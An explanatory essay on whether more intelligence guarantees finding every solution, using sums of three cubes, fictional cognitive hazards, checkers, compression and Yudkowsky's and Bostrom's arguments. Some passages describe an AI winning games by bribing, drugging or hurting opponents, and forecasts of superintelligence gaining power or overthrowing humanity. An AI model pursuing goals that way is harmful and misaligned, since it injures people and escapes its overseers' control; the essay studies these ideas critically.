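# Cognitive hazards and the limits of search: does greater intelligence guarantee finding every possible solution?

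## What it means for a search to find everything possible

To search is to look through a set of options for one with a wanted property. An *optimiser* is a system that searches for an option that scores high by some measure, such as a chess program looking for a strong move or a chemist screening compounds for one that kills a bacterium. The *search space* is the set of all candidates the optimiser could in principle consider. The *artefact* is what it looks for, which may be a proof, a molecule, a plan, an image or a text. A *verifier* is a test of whether a candidate has the wanted property; the chemist tests each compound on a dish of bacteria.

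The simplest method is *exhaustive search*, which means running the verifier on every candidate. To write 29 as a sum of three squares, for example, we only need to try whole numbers from 0 to 5, because 6² is already 36. That gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples to check. One solution is 2, 3 and 4 (4 + 9 + 16 = 29). If no triple had worked, the same 216 checks would have proved that no solution exists. With cubes, as Quanta Magazine explains, the search space is infinite, because the cube of a negative number is negative and two enormous cubes can nearly cancel, leaving a small number.

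When a searcher can check every candidate, greater intelligence only makes the search faster. Intelligence matters most when there are too many candidates to check, and it helps by exploiting *structure*, meaning regularity that lets the searcher skip most of them.

### The assumption and its four conditions

A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical system far better than any human at almost every cognitive task, though still subject to logic and physics. Arguments about such systems often rest on the unstated assumption that, for any goal, a sufficiently intelligent optimiser will find something that achieves it.

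People who accept this assumption tend to have a weaker claim in mind, that more intelligence raises the chance of success at most goals. Hardly anyone disputes that. The assumption itself is that for every goal, some level of intelligence is enough to reach it. A single goal that no intelligence could reach would refute it as a universal law. It might still hold as a rule of thumb, and then the dispute is over how good a rule it is.

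For the assumption to hold of a particular goal, four things have to be true.

1. The artefact exists. Somewhere in the search space there is at least one candidate with the property sought.
2. The optimiser can reach it with the computation available, in the time available.
3. The information available singles it out. Take a lock with a four-digit code that jams after one wrong attempt. The right code exists, and listing all 10,000 candidates takes no effort, but a newcomer with no clue about the code cannot do better than guess.
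4. Somebody can make the artefact and use it. The design of a perfect drug achieves nothing if no laboratory can synthesise the molecule or the patient will not take it.

Call these conditions E, C, I and U. The chance of success is then a product of conditional probabilities, in which the upright bar stands for "given that":

P(success) = P(E) × P(C | E) × P(I | E, C) × P(U | E, C, I)

No probability is greater than 1, so the last three factors can only shrink the first or leave it alone. The product therefore never exceeds P(E). Some invented numbers show how this plays out for an artefact to which we give a 10 per cent chance of existing:

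| Optimiser | Exists | Reachable | Singled out | Usable | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Very strong | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.081 |
| Perfect | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The very strong optimiser is sixteen times as likely to succeed as the modest one, but any further increase in intelligence adds less than two percentage points. If the value in the first column were 0.90, the very strong optimiser would succeed about 73 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement about a given artefact can therefore come from that value, which intelligence does not affect.

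P(E) is our degree of belief that the artefact is in the search space, here 0.10. The artefact is either there or it isn't, and a smarter searcher may find out sooner without changing that fact. P(E) does depend on how we state the goal. "Get across the river" allows a bridge, a boat, a tunnel or a long walk upstream, and the first condition requires only that one of these exist. "Get across on a bridge made of wet paper" requires that one particular kind of bridge exist. A defender of the assumption can fairly say that people underrate P(E) because they think of one route to a goal and forget the others. That reply applies well to goals defined by their outcome, but much less well to goals that specify the kind of artefact to be used.

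### Sums of three cubes

Number theory offers a problem that isolates the first two conditions. Given a whole number k, find integers x, y and z (positive, negative or zero) such that

x³ + y³ + z³ = k.

A computer can check a proposed solution with exact arithmetic in an instant, even when the numbers are very long. Since nobody has to collect data or build anything, the search can fail only if no solution exists or if finding one takes too much computation.

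For some k the answer is easy: 29 = 3³ + 1³ + 1³. For others it is impossible, and the proof is short. Every integer has the form 3m, 3m + 1 or 3m − 1. The cube of the first is 27m³, and the cubes of the other two are

(3m ± 1)³ = 27m³ ± 27m² + 9m ± 1.

Any integer can be written as 3k + r, where k is an integer and r is −1, 0 or 1, and its cube is 27k³ + 27k²r + 9kr² + r³. Every term before the last is a multiple of 9, so the cube is at most 1 away from a multiple of 9. The sum of three cubes is therefore at most 3 away from a multiple of 9. A number that leaves remainder 4 or 5 when divided by 9 is 4 away from the nearest multiple, so it can't be the sum of three integer cubes. For example, 32 leaves remainder 5, so it has no solution. The proof rules out all of the infinitely many possible triples, so no future computer will find one that works.

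The number 42 leaves remainder 6, so the proof does not apply to it. For decades nobody knew whether it had a solution. Andrew Booker of the University of Bristol and Andrew Sutherland of MIT found one in September 2019:

(−80,538,738,812,075,974)³ + 80,435,758,145,817,515³ + 12,602,123,297,335,631³ = 42

*On a question of Mordell* (Booker and Sutherland, 2020) describes the method, which is a good example of using structure. Since x³ + y³ equals k − z³ and factors into (x + y)(x² − xy + y²), x + y must divide k − z³. Let d be the absolute value of x + y. For each value of d, the search considers only those z whose cube leaves the same remainder as k when divided by d. Once d and z are fixed, suitable x and y exist only if 3d(4|k − z³| − d³) is a perfect square. The search therefore covers a small fraction of the possible pairs (d, z) instead of triples (x, y, z), and further tests of the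 same sort rule out more pairs. In the paper's example, with k = 33, d = 5 and z up to 10¹⁶, these tests cut 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates to about 5.5 × 10⁹, a reduction by a factor of more than 360,000.

Even so, the search was enormous, running on a network of about 500,000 volunteers' personal computers. The headline of Science Times' *The problem with 42 has been solved* (2019) puts the computing time at one million hours, a little over a century for a single machine. Booker and Sutherland give only a combined figure for the runs that found the solution for 42 and a new one for 3, which is several hundred core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year). They say it is difficult to be more precise because the volunteers' machines varied.

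The result for 3 is the more instructive of the two. In 1953 the mathematician Louis Mordell asked whether 3 had any solutions besides 1, 1, 1 and 4, 4, −5. Computers searched for more than sixty years without finding any, and *After cracking the 'sum of cubes' puzzle for 42* (2021) reports that many people came to believe there were none. Then Booker and Sutherland's program found a solution whose two largest numbers have 21 digits. The doubters had relied on failed searches that covered only the smaller numbers in an infinite range. Booker, quoted in Science Times, compared the work to predicting earthquakes, saying that "we have only rough probabilities to go by."

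That leaves 114, the smallest number whose status is unknown. It too leaves remainder 6 when divided by 9, so no simple obstruction rules it out. Epoch AI's *Finding three integer cubes that sum to 114* (2026) listed the problem as open in July 2026. Unless computer errors went undetected, past searches have excluded every solution in which the smallest of the three integers, ignoring signs, is at most 10¹⁷, and a partial search has reached 10¹⁹.

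Roger Heath-Brown conjectured in 1992 that every k outside the forbidden remainders, including 114, has infinitely many solutions. Booker and Sutherland compared an averaged form of the conjecture with the known solutions for k up to 1,000 and found a close fit. For 114, the conjecture implies that the expected number of solutions with members up to size B is roughly 0.058 times the natural logarithm of B, which grows very slowly. Epoch AI estimates, on admittedly crude assumptions, that a search as deep as the one already done had about an 8 per cent chance of finding nothing, so its failure is only weak evidence against the conjecture. To raise the expected number of solutions by one, the search would have to reach about 27 million times further, which would take roughly 27 million times the work.

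Someone who trusts the conjecture should put P(E) for 114 near 1 and P(C | E), with present methods and machines, rather low. Intelligence could raise P(C | E), since a new idea might rule out far more candidates than the known tests do, and Epoch AI thinks such an idea is probably necessary. No idea could lead to a solution for 32, because none exists.

The verifier could confirm a correct triple for 114 in a moment, which would settle the question, but no amount of unsuccessful searching can show that no such triple exists. That would take a proof, and mathematicians have no general procedure for deciding whether equations of this kind have solutions.

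### Cognitive hazards

A *cognitive hazard* is an input that harms or takes control of a mind as soon as the person perceives or understands it. The idea comes from fiction. Its best-known modern version is "BLIT", a 1988 short story by the British writer David Langford, published in the magazine *Interzone*. Langford had been reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which explains a theorem about the limits of mathematical proof using the analogy of a record whose vibrations destroy any machine that plays it. He says in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* that he began to wonder about images that the human "optical software" could not process. In the story, terrorists use stencils to spray such images onto walls, wearing distorting goggles for protection, and anyone who sees the images clearly dies.

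He had predecessors. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Basilisks* goes back to an Ambrose Bierce tale of 1889 about a story that kills its readers, and includes a 1978 piece by Christopher Cherniak in which a riddle puts everyone who identifies it into a coma. Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992) brought the motif to a far larger audience. Its virus crashes the brain by way of the visual cortex, and the plot ties it to an ancient virus of language that supposedly lies behind the legend of Babel. The variant word "cognitohazard" comes from the SCP project, a collective work of online fiction, according to The Guardian's *Could AI-generated content be dangerous for our health?*

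A cognitive hazard is different from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of its examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which is harmless to read but dangerous because of what a reader might build with it. A cognitive hazard, by contrast, harms the person who reads or sees it. It also need not be true or even make a claim, since it could be a pattern on a wall. The two ideas overlap in what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, where the way content is presented triggers undesirable mental states. His category is broader in nearly every other respect, since it includes trade secrets and film spoilers as well as weapons.

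This report tests a claim about intelligence with the outlandish idea of images that hack the human brain, partly because the idea has long been a test case. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*, the heroine complains about the "Langford hack" and the effort people waste on the off chance that "if someone could think of it, somehow it could be done." Langford quotes the passage in Ansible's *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* and adds that he hopes she is right to think his images impossible.

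The better reason is that the first condition is in real doubt here. Flashing lights trigger seizures in a small minority of people, and words persuade, but nobody has proved or disproved the existence of a strong cognitive hazard, one that would reliably seize control of an ordinary viewer. The existence of a solution for 114 is also unproven, but a well-tested conjecture supports it, and any proposed solution is easy to check. The only sure way to verify a mind-seizing image is to test it on a human brain, or an extremely faithful model of one, and brains differ. The optimiser would also have to get the image in front of the right person, so this case involves all four conditions.

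The size of a search space tells us very little about whether it contains a particular thing. There are infinitely many triples of integers, but none has cubes that add up to 32, because the remainders that cubes leave on division by 9 rule it out. A small greyscale picture, 256 dots by 256 with 256 shades of grey, has more than 10^157,000 possible forms, but this does not guarantee that one of them is a strong cognitive hazard, although people sometimes feel that it does. Whether such an image exists depends on whether the brain has some regularity that permits it or one that forbids it, and so far nobody has found either. Anyone who puts the chance that a strong cognitive hazard exists at 1 in 100 should put the chance that a superintelligence will find one no higher than that.

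## The case for expecting greater intelligence to find a way

Someone who puts the chance that a strong cognitive hazard exists at 1 in 100 probably got that number by trying and failing to imagine how one would work. People who expect greater intelligence to find a way think this method tends to underestimate P(E), sometimes badly, because what we can imagine depends on what we already know.

The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), an audio version of the blogger Scott Alexander's essays, illustrates the point with a chimpanzee that might feel safe from humans at the top of a tree. The chimpanzee is right that humans climb badly, but it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

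The argument starts from the claim that most real situations contain far more options than we have looked at and work partly by rules we haven't discovered. In such situations, people have repeatedly called a goal impossible and then watched somebody reach it by a route they hadn't considered. A much more intelligent agent would look at more of the options and discover more of the rules. Our failure to see a route is therefore weak evidence that such an agent would fail to find one.

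This view can be understood as a presumption that a sufficiently intelligent optimiser will reach a goal unless we have a firm reason to think the goal unreachable, such as a thoroughly tested law of physics. For example, its best-known proponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believes that no superintelligence could make practical use of faster-than-light travel. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

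### Rich domains and tic-tac-toe

Much of the vocabulary for this view comes from Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed many entries on AI. A *domain* is an area of action with its own options and rules, such as a chessboard or the stock market. A domain is *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and we can't easily use what we know of its workings to prove that an event is impossible or a goal unreachable.

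Tic-tac-toe on paper is a very simple game. It can be played in only 255,168 ways, and a computer can label every position by working backwards from the finished games. On X's turn, a position is a win for X if some move leads to a position already labelled a win for X. It is a loss for X if every move leads to a win for O. Otherwise it is a draw. The computer eventually works back to the empty board and labels it a draw.

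So each player has a way of playing that never loses, and most children can learn it. It works against any opponent, because the labels already allow for every reply, and a more intelligent opponent has the same nine squares to choose from. That is why, as Yudkowsky points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies.

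The same procedure would solve chess if anyone could carry it out, but chess has something like 10^44 legal positions. We can still prove a few things about it, for instance that no player, not even a superintelligence, can deliver checkmate with only a king left.

Domains range in richness from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the internet to the real world as a whole. "Logical" here means that nothing exists except the board and the rules. Go is so complex that programmers struggled with it for decades, yet real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because it involves a real opponent in a real room. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess, including annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, shooting them, moving the pieces while they look away, and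 sabotaging the cameras so that they seem to have cheated. In Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe example, a machine gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

None of this refutes the proof that tic-tac-toe is a draw. A player who bribes the opponent has reached a different goal, getting people to record a win. The last option on the list is to get whatever the win was meant to achieve in an entirely different way. A larger world therefore adds options only when the goal is an outcome in that world, rather than three in a row against someone who keeps playing correctly.

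The argument that real domains are rich also relies on the fact that most real things affect many others, but affecting something isn't the same as controlling it. A working note on the same Arbital page gives the example of throwing a pebble on Earth, which changes the pebble's gravitational pull on the Moon. Nobody expects even a superintelligence to steer the Moon that way, because it could not isolate any effect worth controlling.

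Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* makes a larger concession, that an advanced agent might do no better than a human on a problem that is not rich. A problem is rich in this sense if more computing power finds a better solution than the best so far. It is not rich if all candidate solutions score equally badly except one that no feasible computation can find. The lock with a four-digit code is similar in that no wrong code scores better than another. The presumption in favour of intelligence therefore depends on some imperfect solutions scoring better than others, so that a search can improve on what it has already found.

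### Cognitive uncontainability

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, so we can't predict precisely what it can and can't do. This depends on the domain as well as the agent. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, but the novice knows that it won't tip the board over.

Cognitive uncontainability usually arises because the agent is smarter than we are. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who collects impossibility results about AI, treats the term as another name for AI's unpredictability. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its next move could have played at least as well by making the moves they predicted. But this unpredictability mainly concerns how an agent will reach its goal. We can foresee that a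 top chess program will beat a novice even though we can't foresee its moves.

An agent can also be uncontainable without being smart. Yudkowsky allows that a system less competent than a human overall might still surprise us, because it searches a part of the space that humans find hard to handle. He thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description. Surprise is therefore poor evidence of power, because the options we failed to foresee may all be bad ones.

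In these weak cases, we might still understand the strategy once somebody showed it to us. In cases of *strong* cognitive uncontainability, we would not, because the agent uses facts we don't know. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine people in the 11th century trying to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring in cool water from the river and run it over the surfaces of a room. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, sheds that heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold. Somebody of the time who saw a sketch of the machine would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity could drive a compressor. According to *strong uncontainability*, another entry in the same vocabulary, the same would be true of somebody who hit on the exact blueprint by chance. They could not verify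 the design from the drawing, but they could verify the result by sitting in the room and feeling whether it got cooler.

Believers in strong uncontainability extend the example to us. People in the 10th century had the same brains as people in the 20th, but they couldn't have put a limit on what the 20th century would do. The believers see no reason to assume that we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

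### Yudkowsky's quiz

Yudkowsky also makes the case by example, in a dialogue written as a quiz show. He drafted it in 2024 for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, but left it out and later released it separately. The host asks two contestants, Soberskeptic and Oldhand, whether a superintelligence could perform various feats. Soberskeptic usually says no, and the host usually reveals that somebody has already done it.

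Three of the six questions come from hardware security, where researchers have got information out of computers, or interfered with them, by routes that most people would have thought impossible. Another is about faster-than-light travel, and Oldhand, the believer in superintelligence, answers no. The last asks what a superintelligence could do to a person just by talking.

The remaining question is how small a solar-powered factory could be and still build a complete copy of itself from raw materials, with no outside help. Soberskeptic expects the answer to be somebody's theoretical design, about ten metres on a side, that supposedly copies itself in a week or so and would break down whenever it rained. The host points to a tree, which builds copies of itself mostly from carbon dioxide and rainwater and takes only about 1 per cent of its mass from the soil. Some algae close to a micron (a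 thousandth of a millimetre) in size do the same, and Oldhand puts their fastest copying time at around six hours. Certain bacteria are much quicker, but Oldhand doesn't count them because they rely on other living things for some of the compounds they need.

Oldhand claimed that a superintelligence could certainly get below one micron and one hour, which is more than the algae can support. The one-hour figure comes from theoretical studies of artificial replicators that nobody has built. Even so, the algae growing outside the window showed that Soberskeptic's guess was off by a factor of about ten million in length.

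Oldhand says the examples are meant to break our habit of concluding, with great confidence, that something is impossible when it sounds hard and we can't immediately see how to do it. Oldhand adds that the examples involve only clever humans and natural selection, so a superintelligence should be able to do a good deal more.

Human examples support this more strongly than natural ones. If people have done something, the artefact exists, the available computation and information were enough to find it, and somebody could make it work. All four conditions would also hold for a more capable agent in the same position. The algae prove only that such a thing can exist and run. They evolved by trial and error over an immense stretch of time, so their existence doesn't show how quickly an intelligent designer could produce one from scratch.

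### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a more general version of this view, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually gain all the "important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could provide. He reasons that even a neglected capability will eventually arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

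Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, even with indefinitely long effort. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that gives some important capability, but never do so. He thinks someone could find the underlying idea plausible without believing the conjecture strictly true, and could then look for exceptions.

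EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a common paraphrase of Bostrom's claim, in which humanity will eventually obtain all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. This omits Bostrom's qualifier "important basic" and so makes the claim much stronger. It implies that if a mind-seizing image is physically possible, somebody will eventually be able to make one. Under Bostrom's wording, that follows only if making such images is an important basic capability, which isn't obvious.

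Neither version helps determine whether the artefact exists, since both apply only to what is possible. They also concern a whole civilisation with unlimited time, whereas most arguments about superintelligence concern one agent that wants something fairly soon. The conjecture takes the first condition as given and makes a claim about the second, third and fourth in the very long run.

### Testing the argument

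The obvious weakness of the quiz is that Yudkowsky chose feats that had succeeded. Soberskeptic complains about this after the first question, accusing the host of starting with something provable to make the audience accept something stranger. Suppose 1,000 feats sound impossible to most people, and people or evolution have achieved 900 of them in one world but only 10 in another. A quiz writer who needs four successes can find them in either world, so the quiz is no evidence about which world we live in. If the writer had drawn four feats at random, all four would have been successes about 66 per cent of the time in the first world and about once in 200 million tries in the second.

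The quiz refutes the rule that anything we can't see how to do is impossible, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. But the quiz doesn't show how often the rule is wrong.

A similar argument from human feats has the further problem that intelligence may not explain the feats. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 post, lists people who do things that look like magic. Trevor Rainbolt identified Indonesia from a photograph of blue sky, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering by telephone. Commenters pointed out that Rainbolt's video was a selection of his best guesses, and that he credits his skill largely to practice. Guzmán had money for bribes and a brother who ran the cartel while he was inside. Surrounded bank robbers often have good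 reasons to surrender anyway. If intelligence didn't produce these feats, more intelligence needn't produce greater ones. One commenter replied that a single system with all such skills at once would be a different matter. That seems right, but a combination of known abilities doesn't show that any particular unknown one is possible.

Even if the examples were a fair sample, the argument would still have a logical gap, because the existence of surprising routes to many goals does not show that a route exists to this one. Someone in the 11th century might have wished for a house that stays cool in summer, a voice that carries across the sea, and a machine that runs for ever without fuel. The first two came true by means that nobody at the time could have recognised, but thermodynamics forbids the third. Alchemists wished to turn lead into gold. No chemical recipe can do this, because chemical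 reactions rearrange electrons and leave the nucleus alone, and *strong uncontainability* uses this case to show that we can sometimes set limits even for an arbitrarily smart agent. Yet physicists have since turned minute amounts of lead into gold in particle accelerators, at ruinous expense, so the alchemists' goal was achievable, though not by chemistry.

*The Structure of Opacity*, an essay on the limits of intelligence, states the general position well: a superintelligence would find the shortcuts that exist but could not create ones that don't, and it could not always tell in advance whether a problem had one.

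Yudkowsky's side can reply, as before, that most goals have more than one route, and a little arithmetic shows how much this is worth. Suppose a goal has n possible routes, each with an independent probability p of working. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each route independently has a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 5 per cent with one route, 64 per cent with 20 and more than 99 per cent with 100. Showing that each route is unlikely to work is therefore weak evidence that the goal can't be reached.

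The formula assumes that the routes fail independently, but often they don't. There are countless chemical recipes for turning lead into gold, and they all fail for the same reason. Plans for gaining wealth or winning a war can differ enough to fail independently, but candidates for a mind-seizing image can't, because they all have to act through the same human visual system.

### Caution and forecast

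Besides being a prediction, the presumption is useful in engineering as a precaution. A designer can reasonably assume the worst about an agent without thinking the worst is likely.

The engineering version is clearest in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which proposes that designers ask what their AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the answer is something terrible, they should treat that as a bug, even if they are confident the AI will never have such power. Similarly, if NASA engineers found that an alignment of four planets would crash their software and blow up a rocket, they would fix the software whether or not they expected such an alignment in the next hundred years. According to the same page, guessing an agent's real capabilities is still "a reasonable project" and useful for choosing backup measures, such as an enclosure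 that blocks radio signals, but safety should not depend on those guesses.

Arbital also says we should assign at least a one-in-three probability that any given superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a machine that only tells us what can be proved in standard set theory. Arbital uses this figure to make a vague claim definite, and does not derive it from data. The figure is the probability that we can't foresee the agent's options, which is different from the probability that the agent will reach any given goal.

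If a danger has probability q and would cause a loss of L, a precaution that prevents it at cost c is worth taking when qL is greater than c. The loss must be more than three times the cost if q is one in three, and more than a hundred times the cost if q is one in a hundred. Most precautions against the loss of a civilisation pass both tests. The complaint that Yudkowsky chose favourable examples may therefore justify a much lower q without changing what a careful designer should do. The difference between finding some route and finding a particular one doesn't change it much either, since the designer has to guard against all the routes at once.

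The cautious version may take too much effort to follow, or may not be feasible. A commenter on the omnipotence test agreed that such safety would be nice to have, but called it very ambitious for an AI built from many interacting parts, since the whole would have to stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the others did not. The commenter didn't expect such large gaps to open unnoticed, and thought designers could say fairly precisely how large a gap was tolerable. Someone replied that a well-designed system should detect the gap and shut itself down. A related comment on Arbital's page about advanced agents says that Yudkowsky seems to switch between extremely powerful agents and agents that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. An assumption suited to the first kind may require unnecessary effort when applied to the second.

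Forecasters need more than this because they have to say what an agent will probably achieve. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) forecast human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their first premise is that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. They cite the game of Go, in which AI went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit, but it is much weaker evidence about goals that lack Go's exact rules, perfect verifier and millions of practice games.

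Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes this sort of criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its review says the book leaves several questions open, including whether a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers didn't intend) would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In October 2026, Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later systems will at some point exceed human intelligence, and that his argument requires nothing more complicated than this.

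Alexander's reply addresses the complaint that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but it supports only the weaker claim that smarter systems will succeed more often. Pinker's point about observation concerns the third condition, which greater intelligence doesn't automatically satisfy. However, Yudkowsky wrote the story "That Alien Message" partly to suggest that a good enough reasoner needs far less data than we suppose.

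The selection of examples and the gap between routes both seriously weaken a forecast, especially one that names a specific artefact. They do less to weaken the forecast that a superintelligence would find some way to gain power, because many different plans could achieve that goal. An engineer could therefore put the chance that a mind-seizing image exists at 1 in 100 and still refuse to let anyone's safety depend on there being none.

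## Solutions that do not exist

An artefact can be missing from a search space for several reasons, and the reason determines how sure we can be that it is missing. If logic rules it out, no later discovery can change that. If the laws of physics rule it out, we can be only as confident as we are in those laws. Usually neither logic nor the laws of physics settle whether it is missing, and somebody has to investigate nature to find out.

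### Checkers and compression

No checkers strategy guarantees a win from the starting position. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many for the team to label them all as a computer can with tic-tac-toe. Their program instead worked backwards from finished games to label all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces as a win, a loss or a draw. It also searched forwards from the start, following lines of play until they reached a labelled position. They reach one fairly soon because players must capture when they can, which reduces the number of pieces. To prove that a player can hold the draw, the program needed to find only one good move for that player at each turn, but had to answer every move the opponent might make. The forward search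 therefore took only roughly 10^14 steps.

The project to solve checkers stopped in 1996, when the problem still looked too hard, and restarted in 2001 on much faster machines. A database that had taken seven years to compute then took a month. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* incorrectly describes dozens of computers working night and day for 18 years.

A proof this long could contain a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency, and other people independently verified some of the computations. The team also argues that a single wrong label deep in the game would almost certainly not change the final result. If the proof is right, a superintelligence can never beat someone who follows the drawing strategy.

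Lossless compression rewrites a file in a shorter form from which we can recover the original exactly. Nobody can build a compressor that does this for every file. There are four two-bit files (00, 01, 10 and 11) but only three shorter ones (0, 1 and the empty file). If a compressor shortened all four, at least two would become the same file, and we could not tell which original to restore.

The same thing happens with files of 100 bits. There are 2^100 of them, but the number of shorter files is

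1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^99 = 2^100 − 1,

which is one too few. Most files can't shrink by much, either. To save at least 10 bits, the compressor must turn a file into one of the 2^91 − 1 files that have 90 bits or fewer, so it can do this for fewer than 1 in 512 of the originals.

Compressors are useful anyway, because the files people keep are full of patterns. The checkers database, for example, labels each position as a win, loss or draw. A byte can normally hold five of these labels, since five labels have 3^5 = 243 combinations and a byte has 256 values. The team's compressor fitted the labels for an average of 154 positions into each byte.

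The counting argument covers every possible compressor, including those nobody has thought of. The proof doesn't depend on what we can imagine, so it applies to any compressor a superintelligence could design.

A proof about a real machine is less reliable, because the machine may not match the proof's assumptions. One question in Yudkowsky's quiz is about a program that provably never writes to a certain part of a computer's memory, given the layout of the transistors and their usual behaviour. Soberskeptic says that even a superintelligence inside the program couldn't write there. But security researchers have found that reading some memory cells in a rapid pattern can flip bits in the cells next to them, an attack called Rowhammer. The theorem remains true, but it applies only to chips whose cells don't interfere with each other.

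### Faster-than-light travel

Claims of physical impossibility depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong. Soberskeptic notes, when discussing faster-than-light travel, that people 200 years ago did not have the true theory of physics, and perhaps we don't either. Oldhand is still willing to say that no superintelligence could make a first crossing between galaxies much faster than light. The case in the quiz rests on relativity and two observations about the universe.

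The first is that the sky looks empty. If travel much faster than light were practical, a single expanding species could quickly spread across a vast region. Oldhand imagines two parents having four children every hundred years, which doubles the population each century. After 10,000 years it would have grown by a factor of about 10^30, which is more than the estimated number of stars in the observable universe. Yet nobody has mined our asteroid belt, and we don't see stars surrounded by solar panels glowing in the infrared. Aliens choosing to hide or stay at home would explain this only if nearly all of them did so.

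The second observation is that the Sun formed early in the period when stars can support life. Some stars will burn for trillions of years, so if nobody took their planets first, most civilisations should arise much later than ours. The quiz's host infers that we find ourselves this early because colonists will eventually take the remaining planets, so later civilisations will have nowhere to evolve. With faster-than-light travel, colonists would have filled the universe sooner, and we should find ourselves even earlier in that period.

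Commenters on the quiz raised several objections:

- Life may be so rare that nobody else is in range. A universe with no other travellers looks the same whether or not they could have exceeded the speed of light.
- A drive might work between stars but not between galaxies. We would then have far fewer possible visitors to explain away.
- The claim that the Sun is early assumes that red dwarfs, which are small and very long-lived stars, can support complex life. If they can't, the Sun isn't especially early.

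A defender answered the first objection by saying that if life were extremely rare, we would expect to find ourselves in an older universe, which would have had more time to produce it. But this treats us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Another commenter illustrated the difficulty with a species in which everyone has ten children until the species dies out all at once. By the same reasoning, every member of every generation would conclude that they were probably in the last one. Most would be right, because the last generation is by far the largest, but everyone in the earlier generations would be wrong.

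The astronomical argument therefore adds only a little to the case against faster-than-light travel, which rests mainly on relativity. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes an Arbital entry that also treats the absence of visible aliens as only "weak evidence" about what the most powerful agents could do. Somebody who doubts the physics shouldn't find that absence very reassuring.

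### Bostrom's urn

We can't deduce from the known laws of nature whether most artefacts are possible. A chemist can't deduce from quantum mechanics whether a pill could cure a certain cancer without harming the patient, because that depends on how particular proteins and cells happen to work. The same is true of weapons, and of texts meant to have a certain effect on readers.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

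Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed by this, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Governments could hardly have kept the method secret or confiscated the materials, and a few people would have used it to destroy cities. Nobody in 1933 knew enough to rule out an easy method.

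Bostrom calls the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball the vulnerable world hypothesis. More precisely, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does claim that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, we will eventually draw it, which resembles his technological completion conjecture.

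Scientists can sometimes settle such a question by calculation before anyone tries the experiment. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954, however, American scientists calculated that a new bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield about 6 megatons and at most 8. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

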